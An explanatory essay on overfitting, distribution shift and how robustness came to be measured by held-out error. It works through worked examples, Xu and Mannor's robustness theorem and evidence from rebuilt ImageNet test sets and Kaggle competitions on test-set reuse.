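# Overfitting, robustness and the case for tolerating error in machine learning

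## Training error, held-out error and distribution shift

In machine learning, a model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a prediction, such as the word "dog". A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions agree well with a collection of examples for which people already know the right answer. The goal is good predictions on photographs that nobody has labelled yet, but a model can agree perfectly with its examples and be useless on anything else. One way this happens is overfitting, in which the model learns accidental patterns in its particular examples. Robustness is a looser term that roughly means the ability to keep working when conditions change. People often call a model robust once it does about as well on some examples set aside before training as on the examples used in training. That check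 works well for overfitting, but it can't detect a change in conditions, because the examples set aside come from the same collection as the rest.

### Measuring error

To measure how well a model does, one needs a loss, a rule that turns a prediction and the right answer into a number, larger for worse predictions. In classification the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and its average is the share of mistakes. For quantities such as prices a common choice is the squared difference. Training error is the average loss on the examples the model was fitted to. For a model f and n examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where x is the input and y the right answer (the label):

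training error = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Held-out error is the same average over examples from the same source that were not used in fitting. The train-test gap is held-out error minus training error.

Both averages estimate the expected loss over everything the source might produce, which nobody can compute. Held-out error is a much better estimate. The chapter *Generalization in Classification* in Dive into Deep Learning, an online textbook, compares the task to estimating the average height of a population. For a fixed classifier and fresh examples, the share of mistakes is a sample mean, which is correct on average and has a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/n). About 2,500 examples reduce that limit to one percentage point, and about 10,000 give 95% confidence that the estimate is within one point of the true error rate. Training error has no such guarantee,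 because training selects the model to make that error small. A program that memorises its examples in a look-up table has zero training error but can only guess on any other example.

Error on held-out examples is called validation error when people use the examples to choose between models, and test error when they keep the examples back for the final report. If they choose models by their test scores, they can fit accidents of the test set as well, a problem that Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues call adaptive overfitting in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*.

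### A curve through five points

Suppose the input x is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and a fair coin toss decides whether the label y is x + 1 or x − 1. No model can predict the toss, so no model can have an expected squared error below 1. Now suppose the training sample has one example at each x and the tosses happen to alternate, giving y = 1, 0, 3, 2, 5.

We can fit three models to these data. The first predicts the average label, 2.2, for every x. The second is the best-fitting straight line, y = x + 0.2. The third is a polynomial of degree four, whose five coefficients let it pass through all five points exactly. On new examples from the same source, the line is off by 0.8 or 1.2, so its average squared error is 1.04. The polynomial has in effect memorised one old coin toss for each x. Half the time the new toss matches the old one and the polynomial is exactly right. Otherwise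 it is off by 2, which gives a squared error of 4.

| Model | Training error | Held-out error (expected) | Train-test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.04 | 0.08 |
| Straight line | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| Degree-four polynomial | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The polynomial overfits, meaning that it has fitted accidents of the sample, and its held-out error is about twice that of the line fitted to the same five points. The constant is too simple to capture the pattern, so it underfits. Its gap between training and held-out error is as small as the line's, but it does the worst of the three on new data.

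Overfitting happens when a model has too much freedom for the number of examples it is trained on. One remedy is a simpler model. Another is regularization, a family of techniques that keep a flexible model from following its data too closely. The simplest remedy is more data. With a hundred examples at each x, the polynomial would run through five averages instead of five single tosses, and its held-out error would fall to about 1.01.

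Usage in the field is less consistent than this. Hsu (2020), in *Discussion on generalization and margins*, notes that "generalization error" can mean either the error on new data or the difference between that and training error. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, says that a model with a large gap between training and held-out error overfits. But the book's chapter *Generalization* warns that the best deep-learning models often do far better on training data than on held-out data, and that the gap matters only to the extent that it prevents lower held-out error. Roelofs and colleagues observe that people use "overfitting" for any unwanted drop in performance. This broadest sense covers failures with quite different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

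### The assumption of a single distribution

Everything so far assumes that the training and held-out examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that they all come from the same distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each pairing of input x and label y. "Independent" means that no draw influences another. Held-out error can predict the error in use only if the examples met in use also come from that distribution.

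Shuffling a collection and splitting it at random makes the training and held-out data similar, but it does not ensure that either resembles the data the model will be used on. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022), a practical guide for engineers, gives the example of an app that finds cats in its users' photographs. The developers have 10,000 photographs from users and 200,000 from the web. If they shuffle them together, about 95% of the held-out images will come from the web, so the held-out error will mostly measure how the model does on images the app won't be used on. Ng advises building the held-out set from the kind of data one expects to encounter in use and wants the model to do well on.

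The assumption can fail for ordinary reasons. Slides from the University of Washington's *Deep Learning Generalization* mention image collections scraped in slightly different ways, and medical data on patients who were tested because they already had symptoms. Using the model can also make the assumption fail. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in Dive into Deep Learning describes a lender that finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers, and starts lending on that basis. Soon all applicants wear Oxfords without having become more creditworthy.

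### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one met in use. Without some limit on the difference, nothing can be learned that is sure to survive it. The same chapter of Dive into Deep Learning imagines that all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs "cats" while the pictures stay as they were: no amount of study of the old labels, or of new pictures without labels, would reveal the change. Useful theory therefore assumes that some part of the distribution stays put. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it up,

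P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y),

and the standard kinds of shift come from letting one factor move while the other stays fixed.

**A change in the inputs**, or covariate shift, alters the distribution P(x) but not the relation P(y given x). For example, a model that learned cats and dogs from photographs might now have to sort cartoons. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University explain that this would not harm a model that had the relation right everywhere, but most models are approximations that fit best where their training data lay. In the five-point example, at x = 5, a value the source never produced, the straight line predicts 5.2 and the polynomial predicts 36. Here the shift makes an overfitted model far worse, but it can also hurt a model that hasn't overfitted.

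When the distribution of inputs shifts, errors concentrate on inputs that were rare or absent in training. The shift can often be detected without new labels by training a second classifier to distinguish the training inputs from new ones. If it can tell them apart, the distribution has changed. The classifier's output can also be used to estimate how many times as likely each training input is in use as in the training data, and the original model can be refitted with these ratios as weights. This correction requires the training data to include some inputs of the new kind, since otherwise the weights would have to be infinite. For example, a training set of only photographs can't be reweighted to represent cartoons.

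In **label shift**, the frequency of labels, P(y), changes while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x given y), stays the same. Diseases are the usual example, since an illness can become rarer without any change in its symptoms. Suppose a diagnostic model is right nine times in ten, for the sick and the healthy alike, and that half the people in the collected data were sick, but only one in a hundred is sick in use. The model's error is still 10%, but only about one in twelve of the people it flags is now ill, compared with nine in ten before. A rule that declared everyone healthy would be wrong just 1% of the time. The best decision threshold has therefore changed even though the model's error rate has not. If the error rates had differed between the sick and the healthy, the overall error rate would have changed too.

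The correction is again a reweighting, this time by label. One can estimate the new label frequencies from how often the model predicts each label in use and how often it mistakes each label for another on held-out data. This works only if the model was reasonably accurate to begin with and no new labels have appeared.

**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, P(y given x). In Ng's example, a model that predicts house prices from floor area in Detroit will be badly wrong in New York, where a house of the same size costs far more. The Carnegie Mellon notes also cite Google Flu Trends, which estimated the prevalence of influenza from search queries and stopped working once the link between searches and illness changed. The inputs may look exactly as they did before, so detecting the problem requires fresh labels. Fixing it usually requires them too, either to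 retrain from scratch after an abrupt change or to continue training on recent data when the drift is slow. Sometimes the cause is a missing input. In the housing example, adding the city as an input lets one model fit both Detroit and New York.

Adding more examples from the old source is the simplest cure for overfitting, but it would only teach the Detroit model more about Detroit. A better split of the old data would not reveal the problem either. The Carnegie Mellon notes point out that cross-validation, in which each slice of a data set takes a turn as the held-out part, cannot detect shift; that requires comparing different data sets. The notes describe a student project that classified tissue samples as healthy or diseased. The classifier did extremely well in cross-validation but failed on new samples, because the pathologists had photographed the healthy tissue with light from the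 left and the diseased tissue with light from the right, and the classifier had learned the direction of the light.

People also describe shifts as occurring over time, between places or between groups of people. *Distribution shift*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, treats these as a separate classification that can be combined with the kinds above. A change over time, for instance, may alter the inputs, the label frequencies, the relation between inputs and labels, or several of these together.

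### Splitting the error in use

A simple identity keeps overfitting and shift apart:

error in use = training error + (held-out error − training error) + (error in use − held-out error)

A model's error in use equals training error + (held-out error − training error) + (error in use − held-out error). This holds for any model because the extra terms cancel. Overfitting appears in the first bracket and distribution shift in the second.

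Ng uses the same breakdown of error to decide what engineers should work on. Take a cat detector with 1% error on its training images, 1.5% on unseen images from the same source and 10% on images from the app's users. Error rises by only half a point on the unseen images and by another 8.5 points on users' images, so work on overfitting would be wasted. If the figures are 10%, 11% and 20%, there is still hardly any overfitting, but the model does poorly even on its training data and there is a nine-point mismatch between the two sources. The diagnosis needs a held-out set from each source. If engineers knew only the first detector's 1% training error and 10% error on users' images, they could not tell whether it had memorised its examples or had learned from images unlike the users'.

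The identity helps classify some borderline cases. Ng imagines a team that wants speech recognition to work in cars and mixes 1,000 hours of clean speech with a single hour of car noise, played over and over. Ng says the system may "overfit" to that one hour. It would still do well on held-out clips made with the same hour of noise, and the fault would show only with the noise of another car. The resulting error therefore belongs to the change between held-out data and use.

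The gap between held-out error and error in use can include more than distribution shift. If people have chosen models by their scores on the held-out set, held-out error is too low, so performance appears to worsen in use. Chance variation in a small sample also contributes to the gap. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They split the drop into an adaptivity gap (the effect of choosing models by the old test set), a distribution gap and sampling error. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error accounts for about a point either way. The latest models lost the least accuracy, although heavy reuse of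 the old test set should have hurt them most. Recht and colleagues concluded that most of the drop came from a difference in distribution.

### The background and the shape

The identity matters most when it would lead to a different choice of model than the held-out score. Suppose two models label pictures of animals. Model A uses only the background, which matches the label in 95% of the collected pictures but only 50% of the pictures it is given in use. Model B uses the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time in both.

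| | Training error | Held-out error | Train-test gap | Change from held-out to use | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 5% | 0 | +45 points | 50% |
| Model B (shape) | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 10% |

Anyone who chooses by held-out error picks A, and in use A is wrong five times as often as B. Neither model has overfitted. The held-out measurement was also accurate, since A's error on the collected kind of picture is 5%, and a larger held-out set would only increase confidence in choosing A. A would have been the correct choice if the background had matched the label more than 90% of the time in use, but that rate cannot be determined from the collected data.

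The kind of shift depends on what counts as the input. A person can determine the label from the whole picture, so for a person only the mix of pictures has changed, which is a change in the inputs. Model A uses only the background, and the relation between background and label has changed, as if Detroit prices had been replaced by New York prices.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a data set with nearly these proportions, called Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In the test set, each type of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. A standard image network, trained in the usual way, reached 97.3% average accuracy when the researchers weighted the test results to match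 the training mix, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A network that used only the background would have scored zero on that combination, so this one was evidently using the bird as well.

In the real case, the network classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, the rarest combination. Its accuracy on the worst group was 40 points lower in testing than in training, which looks like overfitting to a handful of examples. The average hides this gap because the group is so small. With ordinary training, much stronger regularization, the standard cure for overfitting, lowered accuracy on the worst group to 21.3%, because a network that could no longer fit every picture misclassified the rare ones first. Accuracy there rose to 84.6% only when Sagawa and colleagues combined the regularization with a training method that minimises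 the loss of whichever group is doing worst.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), which still uses Waterbirds as a benchmark, reports that three of the species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds, and that this mislabelling makes some methods score better on a deliberately shifted version of the data than on the original.

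## How robustness came to be measured by held-out error

Model A, the classifier that identifies animals by their backgrounds, makes mistakes as often on its training pictures as on held-out ones. This makes it robust under the definition in Wikipedia's article on robustness in computer science. According to the article, for a learning algorithm to be robust, either "the testing error has to be consistent with the training error" or its performance has to stay stable after someone adds noise to the data. The article links the phrase "robust machine learning" to Wikipedia's article on overfitting, and it cites a question-and-answer page on ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, as the source of its definition.

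The same article also gives a quite different definition for software in general, from a 1990 glossary by the engineering association IEEE. It defines robustness as the degree to which a system functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. A tester might type letters into a field meant for numbers, or overload a server. Held-out examples don't test a model this way, because they are ordinary inputs from the same source as the training data. The IEEE definition also requires the system to work, whereas training and test error can be consistent when both are very high. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, accepts that a model that does very badly on both training and test data is still robust, since only the consistency matters. A few lines later, though, the survey extends robustness to shifts between subpopulations and to unfamiliar data.

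### The definition in practice

A blog post by the software company ActiveState repeats Wikipedia's sentence almost word for word and cites Wikipedia. Research papers use the same idea. *Towards a secure Metaverse* proposes a model for detecting anomalies in networks of connected devices that scores 99.98% on training data and 99.99% on test data. The paper takes these high, similar scores as a sign of robust performance. A simpler model in the same comparison scores 87.45% in training and 87.51% in testing, an equally negligible gap, but only 7.67% of the cases it flags are real anomalies.

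*Deep-Learning-Based Classification of Lung Adenocarcinoma and Squamous Cell Carcinoma* uses five-fold cross-validation on one collection of tumour samples "to measure model robustness". Accuracy averages 95.5% and varies by about 1.5 points between folds. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on a lucky split, but it doesn't show how the model would perform on data that differs from that collection. The study's second collection would be more useful for testing that.

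These examples can't show how common the practice is. *Assessing Robustness of Machine Learning Models using Covariate Perturbations* (2024) calls comparing training and held-out performance a common way to measure robustness, but recommends that testers alter the inputs instead. For *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (2025), Balendran, Beji and colleagues collected 274 records to find out which kinds of robustness researchers address. They describe the stability of medical models under perturbations and in new environments as ambiguous and often overlooked.

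### Xu and Mannor's theorem

Robustness is mathematically connected to the train-test gap. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, started from robust optimization, the study of how to find the decision that does best under the worst values of some uncertain quantity. They asked what happens if a learned model treats similar examples similarly.

Before looking at any training data, we divide the set of all possible examples, each an input together with its label, into K non-overlapping cells. One cell might contain pictures that closely resemble each other and all have the label "dog". We then run the learning algorithm on a training set s of n examples. The algorithm is (K, ε(s))-robust if the resulting model's losses on any training example and any other possible example in the same cell differ by at most ε(s). So ε(s), or ε for short, limits how much worse the model can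 do on a new example than on a training example from the same cell.

Some algorithms satisfy this with ε = 0. One divides the inputs into regions and predicts the majority label in each. If each cell lies within one region and has one label, every example in the cell has the same prediction and the same correct answer, so the loss cannot vary. Another produces a classifier whose decision boundary stays at least some fixed distance from every training input. In that case, ε = 0 if each cell is narrower than that distance and has one label.

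The theorem assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the loss never exceeds some number M. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|expected error − training error| ≤ ε + M × √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

The expected error is the average loss over the whole distribution, which held-out error estimates. It can differ from training error in two ways, which correspond to the two terms on the right. A new example may have a different loss from the training examples in its cell, but by at most ε. The training set may also contain too many examples from some cells and too few from others. By a standard inequality, the sum of these discrepancies over all K cells exceeds λ with probability at most 2^K × exp(−nλ²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for λ gives the square root, and each unit of discrepancy can change the average loss by at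 most M.

For a loss between 0 and 1, with 100 cells, 10,000 training examples and δ = 5%, the second term is 0.12. With 10,000 cells it is 1.18, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. Smaller cells usually reduce ε but increase K, and covering a space as large as that of photographs can take an enormous number of cells.

Model A illustrates the theorem. Suppose there are two animals and two backgrounds, and an algorithm that can only use the background. Dividing the pictures into four cells, one for each combination of animal and background, gives ε = 0, because Model A's loss on a picture depends only on the background and the label. Model A is therefore perfectly robust in Xu and Mannor's sense. With 10,000 training pictures, the second term is 0.034, so with 95% confidence the expected error is within 3.4 percentage points of the 5% training error.

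In use, the losses within the cells stay the same, but the cells in which A is wrong contain 50% of the pictures instead of 5%. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the training examples come from the distribution on which the model will be judged. Xu and Mannor extend it to some sequences in which each example depends on the last, but these settle into a single long-run distribution. They leave mismatched training and test data to future work, and conjecture that a similar bound would hold with an extra term for the size of the mismatch.

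Their proof suggests one version of that term, which is M times the sum of the changes in the cells' frequencies. For Model A those changes total 0.9, which puts the term well above the actual 45-point rise in error. But calculating the term requires knowing how often each cell will occur in use, which the collected data can't show.

### A weaker robustness, equivalent to generalisation

Xu and Mannor's other main result, which sounds stronger, is that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". An algorithm generalises, in their sense, if its expected error does not exceed its training error in the limit of ever more training data. Weak robustness compares average losses over whole samples instead of losses on individual examples within a cell. An algorithm is weakly robust if there is a collection of possible test samples, with a total probability approaching 1, such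 that even the worst sample in the collection has an average loss no higher than the training error in the limit.

If an algorithm is weakly robust, almost every test sample has an average loss close to the training error or below it, so the expected error can't be much higher than the training error. If the algorithm is not weakly robust, there are arbitrarily large sample sizes at which a test sample has a fixed chance of doing worse than the training data by a fixed amount. The average loss over a large test sample is close to the expected error, so the expected error must also be higher than the training error, and the algorithm does not generalise.

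Xu and Mannor conclude that robustness is a fundamental property for learning to work. This is true of weak robustness, which requires fresh samples from the same source to have about the same average loss as the training data or a lower one. That requirement is nearly the same as having a small train-test gap. The definition no longer covers disturbances or similar examples, which are most of what people ordinarily mean by robustness, so the equivalence gives no reason to expect a model with a small gap to withstand a change of source.

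### The best classifier can fail the test

The bound can also be uninformative within its own setting. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, consider the Bayes optimal classifier, which predicts the most probable label for each input and so has the lowest possible expected error. If the classes overlap, so that the same input can have either label, even this classifier makes mistakes. Suppose 90% of patients with a certain test result are ill. The best prediction for all of them is "ill", with a loss of 0 for the sick patients and 1 for the healthy ones. If these patients share a cell, the loss within it varies by 1 and so ε = 1. The upper bound on the error is then at least 100%, however many patients the training set contains, and a bound that rules nothing out is called vacuous.

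Than and colleagues' claim that no choice of cells can avoid the problem seems too strong. If we put the sick patients with this test result in one cell and the healthy ones in another, the loss is constant in each cell and ε = 0. Xu and Mannor's majority-vote example and the four cells for Model A both divide the space this way.

The objection still matters in practice, because the cells must be chosen before training and not straddle the line where the model's prediction changes. For a neural network, nobody knows in advance where that line will be. If it crosses even one cell that contains a training example, ε jumps to 1. Many training procedures also involve chance, and the definition requires ε to cover every model they might return.

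Than and colleagues replace the worst cell's ε with an average over all cells, weighting each cell's ε by its share of the training examples. If 100 cells contain equally many examples and the loss varies by 1 in just one of them, this term is 0.01 instead of 1. Another version also replaces the largest difference within each cell with the average difference. The new bounds still assume a single distribution, but they apply to a particular trained model, so researchers can use them to compare models. Two of the bounds were often informative for large networks already trained on ImageNet.

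### Other meanings of the word

Even careful writers use "robustness" for performance on familiar kinds of data. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) ranks systems by how far they can generalise beyond what they have encountered. The lowest rank that involves any generalisation is "local generalization, or 'robustness'", the ability to handle new points from a known distribution, given plenty of examples from it, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs of the usual kind. The next rank, which Chollet calls flexibility, is the ability to cope with situations that a system's developers could not have foreseen, though many other researchers would call that robustness.

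Chollet does not suggest that local generalisation is enough for every purpose. He thinks a score on a task is the right measure only if all one wants from the system is to do that task as originally specified. A self-driving car needs to do more than that. So the disagreement with people who want robustness to cover unfamiliar conditions is partly about terminology.

Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, have a different complaint, that researchers mostly measure robustness to changes in the inputs with ordinary accuracy, a practice for which they see no theoretical justification. Accuracy can hide instability. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 pictures correctly both before and after blurring, but the ten it gets wrong afterward are all pictures it got right before. The blur has changed its answers on 20 pictures without changing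 its accuracy.

Their alternative, called Posterior Agreement, compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the labels before and after a change. In simplified form, it multiplies the two probabilities for each label and adds up the results. If a model gives "dog" a probability of 90% and "cat" 10% on both versions of a picture, the sum is 0.82. If the blur reverses the two probabilities, the sum falls to 0.18. The calculation does not need the right answers, so it works on unlabelled data. Carvalho and colleagues tried the measure on inputs altered to fool the model and on data from new domains, and found that it distinguished between models better than accuracy did. It cannot replace accuracy, however, because a model that confidently labelled every picture "dog" would get a perfect score.

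Formal standards use the term "robustness" more broadly. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on assessing robustness under the European Union's AI Act, the international standard for neural networks defines it as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". This definition doesn't mention invalid inputs or stress, as the IEEE definition does, but it seems to include them. If it is taken literally, no finite set of tests could show that a system meets it.

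Other definitions make robustness testable by limiting which changes count. *Lost in Vagueness*, which also cites Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness as stable predictions under varying inputs, suggests choosing a kind of small perturbation and checking that performance remains similar. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines robustness by whether performance stays within an acceptable tolerance under specified changes to the inputs. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023), a report supported by the Computing Community Consortium, an American research body, includes changes to the task as well as to the environment. All of these definitions require someone to decide which changes matter. Held-out error can be seen as the special case in which the only change is a new sample from the same source.

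### Why the narrow measure spread

Chollet attributes the influence of benchmarks, which score systems on a fixed test set, to their practical advantages. The results are reproducible because the test set does not change, and fair because everyone uses the same one. Benchmarks are also easy to set up and cheap to run many times.

Held-out accuracy also had prominent supporters, including the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that accuracy on test sets is "the criterion for how good the model is". Hall (2016), in *The preoccupation with test error in applied machine learning*, quotes the line and argues that businesses should no longer follow it, because market conditions keep changing after the test data are collected. Hall would prefer firms to measure how much money each model makes once it is running, but admits that this is difficult. Many of the discussions Hall heard in industry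 were still about accuracy on old test sets.

These are reasons for using held-out error, but they don't explain why people began to call the result robustness. One guess is that the wording came from theory. Xu and Mannor's abstract describes robustness as the property that if a test example is similar to a training example, its error is close to the training error. Wikipedia's definition is nearly the same, but without the condition about similarity. Wikipedia doesn't cite their paper for it, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

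Another likely reason is that measuring held-out error requires no guess about the future. A team can split its data at random without saying what might go wrong, and an ordinary training run produces both error rates. A broader test takes more judgement. *Predicting the future of urban ecological resilience in China’s Yellow River Basin* reports both kinds of test under the heading of robustness. Its models explain 94% of the variation in the training data, 89% in the test data, and 86% to 87% under simulated extreme weather or economic shocks. The researchers had to decide what those shocks would look like, and harsher ones could have lowered the score for the same models.

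## The case for held-out error as the main yardstick

People who defend held-out error as the main yardstick argue that a fresh test set gives an unbiased estimate of a model's error without any theory of how the model works. They also like that splitting data at random doesn't require predicting what might go wrong, and they argue that machine learning has advanced through shared test sets. Prominent defenders include Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems; and the statistician David Donoho.

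In *Metascience of pull requests*, Recht (2025) argues that machine learning is statistical prediction, yet classical inferential statistics offers no interesting insight into it and has often given practitioners poor guidance. In *Overfitting to theories of overfitting* (2025), for example, Recht disputes the supposed law that a model must become more sensitive to accidents of its data as it gains the flexibility to fit finer patterns. Recht credits the field's progress mainly to a culture of "frictionless reproducibility", Donoho's phrase for research in which anyone can download the data, rerun the code and compare results on a shared task with an agreed score.

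The practice is older than deep learning. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, traces it to the 1980s, when Charles Wayne, a manager at the American defence research agency DARPA, and the speech researcher Fred Jelinek promoted the "common task framework", in which research groups all work on one problem and submit to the same automatic scoring. Wayne and Jelinek hoped to take the "deceit-and-glamour" out of evaluation and give funders a number they could follow over time. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 63% in 2012 to 91% by 2022. On SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, scores for how closely a model's answer matches the reference answer rose from about 50 in 2016 to over 95.

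Larger datasets and faster computers also contributed to those gains, so the figures don't show how much was due to the shared test sets. But as Miller notes, new methods came with few theoretical guarantees and were ultimately justified by whether they improved the numbers. Without a common score, it would have been much harder to tell which of thousands of ideas worked.

### What a fresh test set guarantees

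*Testing for Overfitting* (2023) complains that people usually justify held-out data with vague heuristics instead of rigorous statistics. The rigorous argument is short. Suppose a team finishes its model and then draws n new examples independently from the source. The test error is then an average of ones and zeros, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray from its expected value, which here is the model's true error:

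probability that |test error − true error| > t ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives t = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n). For 10,000 examples, t is 0.0136, so with 95% confidence the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error. The one-point margin given earlier comes from a normal approximation, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds exactly at every sample size.

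The formula includes no property of the model, which could have ten parameters or a trillion and could have memorised its training set. Xu and Mannor's bound, by contrast, depends on the number of cells needed to cover all possible examples, which is enormous for photographs. To use the formula, someone has to collect labelled examples and keep them out of training.

One test set can also serve many models. Suppose a team fixes k models before looking at the test data. The chance that at least one of the k estimates misses by more than t is at most the sum of the separate chances, or 2k × exp(−2nt²). Solving again,

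t = √(ln(2k/0.05) / 2n).

For 1,000 models and 10,000 held-out examples, the margin of error is 2.3 percentage points, and it applies to all 1,000 models at once. For a million models it is still only 3.0 points, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models. This makes it practical to compare many models without collecting many more examples.

### Why choosing by score breaks the guarantee

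This applies only to a model that is fixed before testing. Researchers normally test a model, look at the score, change something and test again. The second model then depends on the test set through the first model's score, so the test examples are no longer fresh for it. Miller quotes a textbook by Hastie and colleagues, which warns that the chosen model's test error will then underestimate its true error, "sometimes substantially".

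An artificial example shows how much reusing a test set can inflate a score. Suppose a test has two equally common classes and 10,000 examples, and 1,000 models assign labels by coin toss. Each model will score close to 50%. A new model then takes a majority vote among them, reversing the votes of any that scored below 50%. After the reversals, each model's votes match the test answers slightly more often than chance, by about 0.4 percentage points on average. Combining all 1,000 raises the score to about 60% on the test set, though the new model is still right only half the time on new examples.

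The 2.3-point margin covers the first 1,000 models because they existed before anyone saw a score. The last model's score is off by ten points. To cover it, we would have to count every model that this person might have built. Each of the 1,000 models could have scored above or below half, which allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different votes, and counting them all increases the margin to almost 19 points.

Although nobody would seriously build such a model, thousands of researchers who read the same leaderboard and imitate whatever scored well could do something similar without meaning to. We can't tell from the theory how much this happens in practice. Roelofs and colleagues say that real uses of held-out data often fall outside the known guarantees, which leaves their validity "a matter of guesswork".

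### The rebuilt test sets

In the best-known check, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after about a decade of heavy reuse of the originals. Every model lost accuracy on the new sets. On ImageNet the loss equaled about five years of progress in the field, which seems at first to confirm the worst fears about reuse.

The latest models had the most opportunity to adapt to the old images, yet they lost the least accuracy, which suggests that such adaptation did not cause the losses. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so researchers who had used the old test set to pick the better of two models had mostly picked correctly.

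The scores were probably lower because the new images were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. This is reassuring about test-set reuse, but it also shows how sensitive scores are to the choice of images. Although the team tried to copy the original collection procedure, the same models scored more than ten points lower on the new test. The ranking was reliable, but the original scores greatly overstated the models' accuracy on newly collected photographs.

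Miller describes a similar experiment on SQuAD. The researchers used the original question-writing procedure to create a new test set, then ran models from the public leaderboard on it. They found no evidence of adaptive overfitting after more than five years of heavy use of the benchmark.

### The Kaggle competitions

When a test set is rebuilt, any effect of reusing the old one is hard to separate from differences between the old and new examples. Roelofs and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using data from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants can submit predictions repeatedly during a competition, and a public ranking shows their scores on one held-out set. The organisers use a separate test set only once, to decide the final ranking. If entrants had adapted to the public set, their public scores would be systematically better than their final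 ones.

Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings in over one hundred Kaggle competitions over several years. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting across different kinds of data, loss functions, models and human analysts. This variety matters because ImageNet could have been a lucky case, with unusually large test sets and a research community that shared its methods. Kaggle entrants compete directly for the public ranking, so they are obviously tempted to tune their models to it. However, a competition is much shorter than the period in which ImageNet has served as a benchmark, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of a decade of reuse. The ImageNet and Kaggle results are more convincing together than either would be alone.

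### Why reuse does so little harm

The similarity of the models may be part of the answer. Miller reports that many models tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet make extremely similar predictions, and proves that such similarity gives extra protection against overfitting to the test set. The formula for k models assumes the worst case, in which each model is a separate chance to score well by luck. If 1,000 models all make the same predictions, they amount to a single chance, and the margin is 1.4 points instead of 2.3. Real models fall between these two cases.

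Similarity between models also helps explain why rankings are steadier than scores. When two models make similar mistakes, an unusually hard batch of images lowers both scores without changing which is higher. If two models were each wrong on 25% of 10,000 test images and their mistakes were unrelated, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. If they were both right or both wrong on 95% of the images, the standard deviation would be at most about 0.2 points, because only the other 5% could separate them.

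This explanation is reassuring only while models stay similar. A new method that makes quite different mistakes would have a separate chance of scoring well by luck, and would be harder to compare fairly with older methods.

### Recht's three kinds of overfitting

Recht's defence of test sets depends on separating three problems that people call overfitting. Statistical overfitting comes from the chance variation in any finite test set. Adaptive overfitting occurs when people look at the test set too often and then do worse on a new sample from the same source. Contextual overfitting, which most researchers would call distribution shift, occurs when the new data differ from the data used to build the model. Recht and colleagues divided the drop on ImageNet into three corresponding parts: sampling error, an adaptivity gap and a distribution gap.

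Recht thinks the evidence shows that adaptive overfitting is surprisingly hard to produce, but that a benchmark can't predict how a model will do on different data. He therefore defends the held-out score only as a way of comparing models on one source of data.

One critic thinks even the defence against adaptive overfitting is too strong, and ran a simulation to show why. The task was to predict a yes-or-no outcome from three variables, with 400 training examples and 100 test examples. The critic tried 24 settings of one learning method and kept whichever did best on the test set, much as a research field publishes only improvements. In one run, the chosen setting scored 93% on the test set but 91% on 10,000 fresh examples. Over 600 runs, the chosen setting's test score was too high by 1.5 percentage points on average, and too high in 73% of runs.

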